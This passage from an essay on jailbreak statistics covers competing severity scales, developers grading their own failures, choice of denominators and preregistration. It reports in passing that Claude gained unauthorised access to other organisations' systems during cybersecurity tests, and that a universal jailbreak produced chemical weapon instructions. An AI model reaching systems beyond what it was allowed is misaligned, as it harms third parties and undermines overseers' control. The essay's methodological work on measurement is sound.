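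0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a competing scale, a score out of 10 that gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to how many subjects the technique works for and 30% to the quality of the output. In its worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models scores 6.95. The formula does not measure capability gain, so the same jailbreak could be CJS-0 if it produced only what attackers could already get elsewhere.

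The most serious objection is that developers grade their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale and want other developers to join in. But they point out that developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate severity. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.) The rule that reviewers can only raise a level doesn't help much if the developer also sets the four scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing the grading rules and letting an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overrules the expert, published statistics should show it. They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to do the grading and publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long they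 take to fix.

Those statistics would need a denominator too. A company that makes jailbreaks hard to report will record fewer of them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Ten reported jailbreaks in a model with an open, paid programme may be a better record than none in a model without one. To compare the two, readers would need to know how many people looked for jailbreaks in each model and for how long.

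Nobody can add up jailbreaks of different levels either, because Anthropic describes each level as several times more serious than the last but doesn't give a number. One CJS-4 jailbreak is as bad as 27 at CJS-1 if each level is three times as serious as the last, and as bad as 1,000 if each is ten times as serious. Until somebody settles on a multiple, separate counts for each level are more useful than any total.

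### Choosing the unit after seeing the result

Suppose the developer in the invented campaign releases a new version of its model and repeats the test. This time 20 attempts succeed, on 16 goals.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) |
| Goals achieved | 12 of 200 (6%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had halved the attack success rate, while a critic could truthfully announce that the rate had risen by a third. Both changes might be due to chance, which makes the freedom to choose a unit more of a problem. If the new version is no safer than the old one, each unit still has about an even chance of showing an improvement. With four units to choose from, at least one would show an improvement 94% of the time if they varied independently. They rise and fall together to some extent,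 so the real figure would be lower, but still above 50%.

Researchers who invent attacks have the opposite incentive, and allowing more attempts per goal will raise their success rate.

A rate can also change a great deal for legitimate reasons, such as a wider search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. After finding a fourth incident that this search had missed, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found no others as serious.

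Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,600 even though the number of incidents rose. Anthropic widened the search to look for missed incidents and published the counts instead of a rate, so it can't be accused of hiding anything. But someone else could easily quote one in 120 million as the chance that Claude breaks into a real system. A better denominator would be the number of tests in which the model actually had internet access.

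Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before it begins, to avoid choosing it after seeing the results. AI testers could do the same with the unit, the number of attempts, the judge and the stopping rule. But a fixed unit can stop being useful, as the rate per goal does once attackers achieve every goal on every model. A developer that needs to change units can publish both the old and the new rate for the same period, as the IAEA did when it switched its denominator to discharged fuel.

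Reporting two units every time gives some protection even without a plan. In the example, a reader who saw both rates would notice that successes had become rarer but had spread to more goals, which is more informative than either headline. Anthropic does something similar with ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, by publishing the best result from three trials and the average of the three. It also gave the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results. Testers who report two units can still choose which one to put in the headline, so they should also name the main one in advance.
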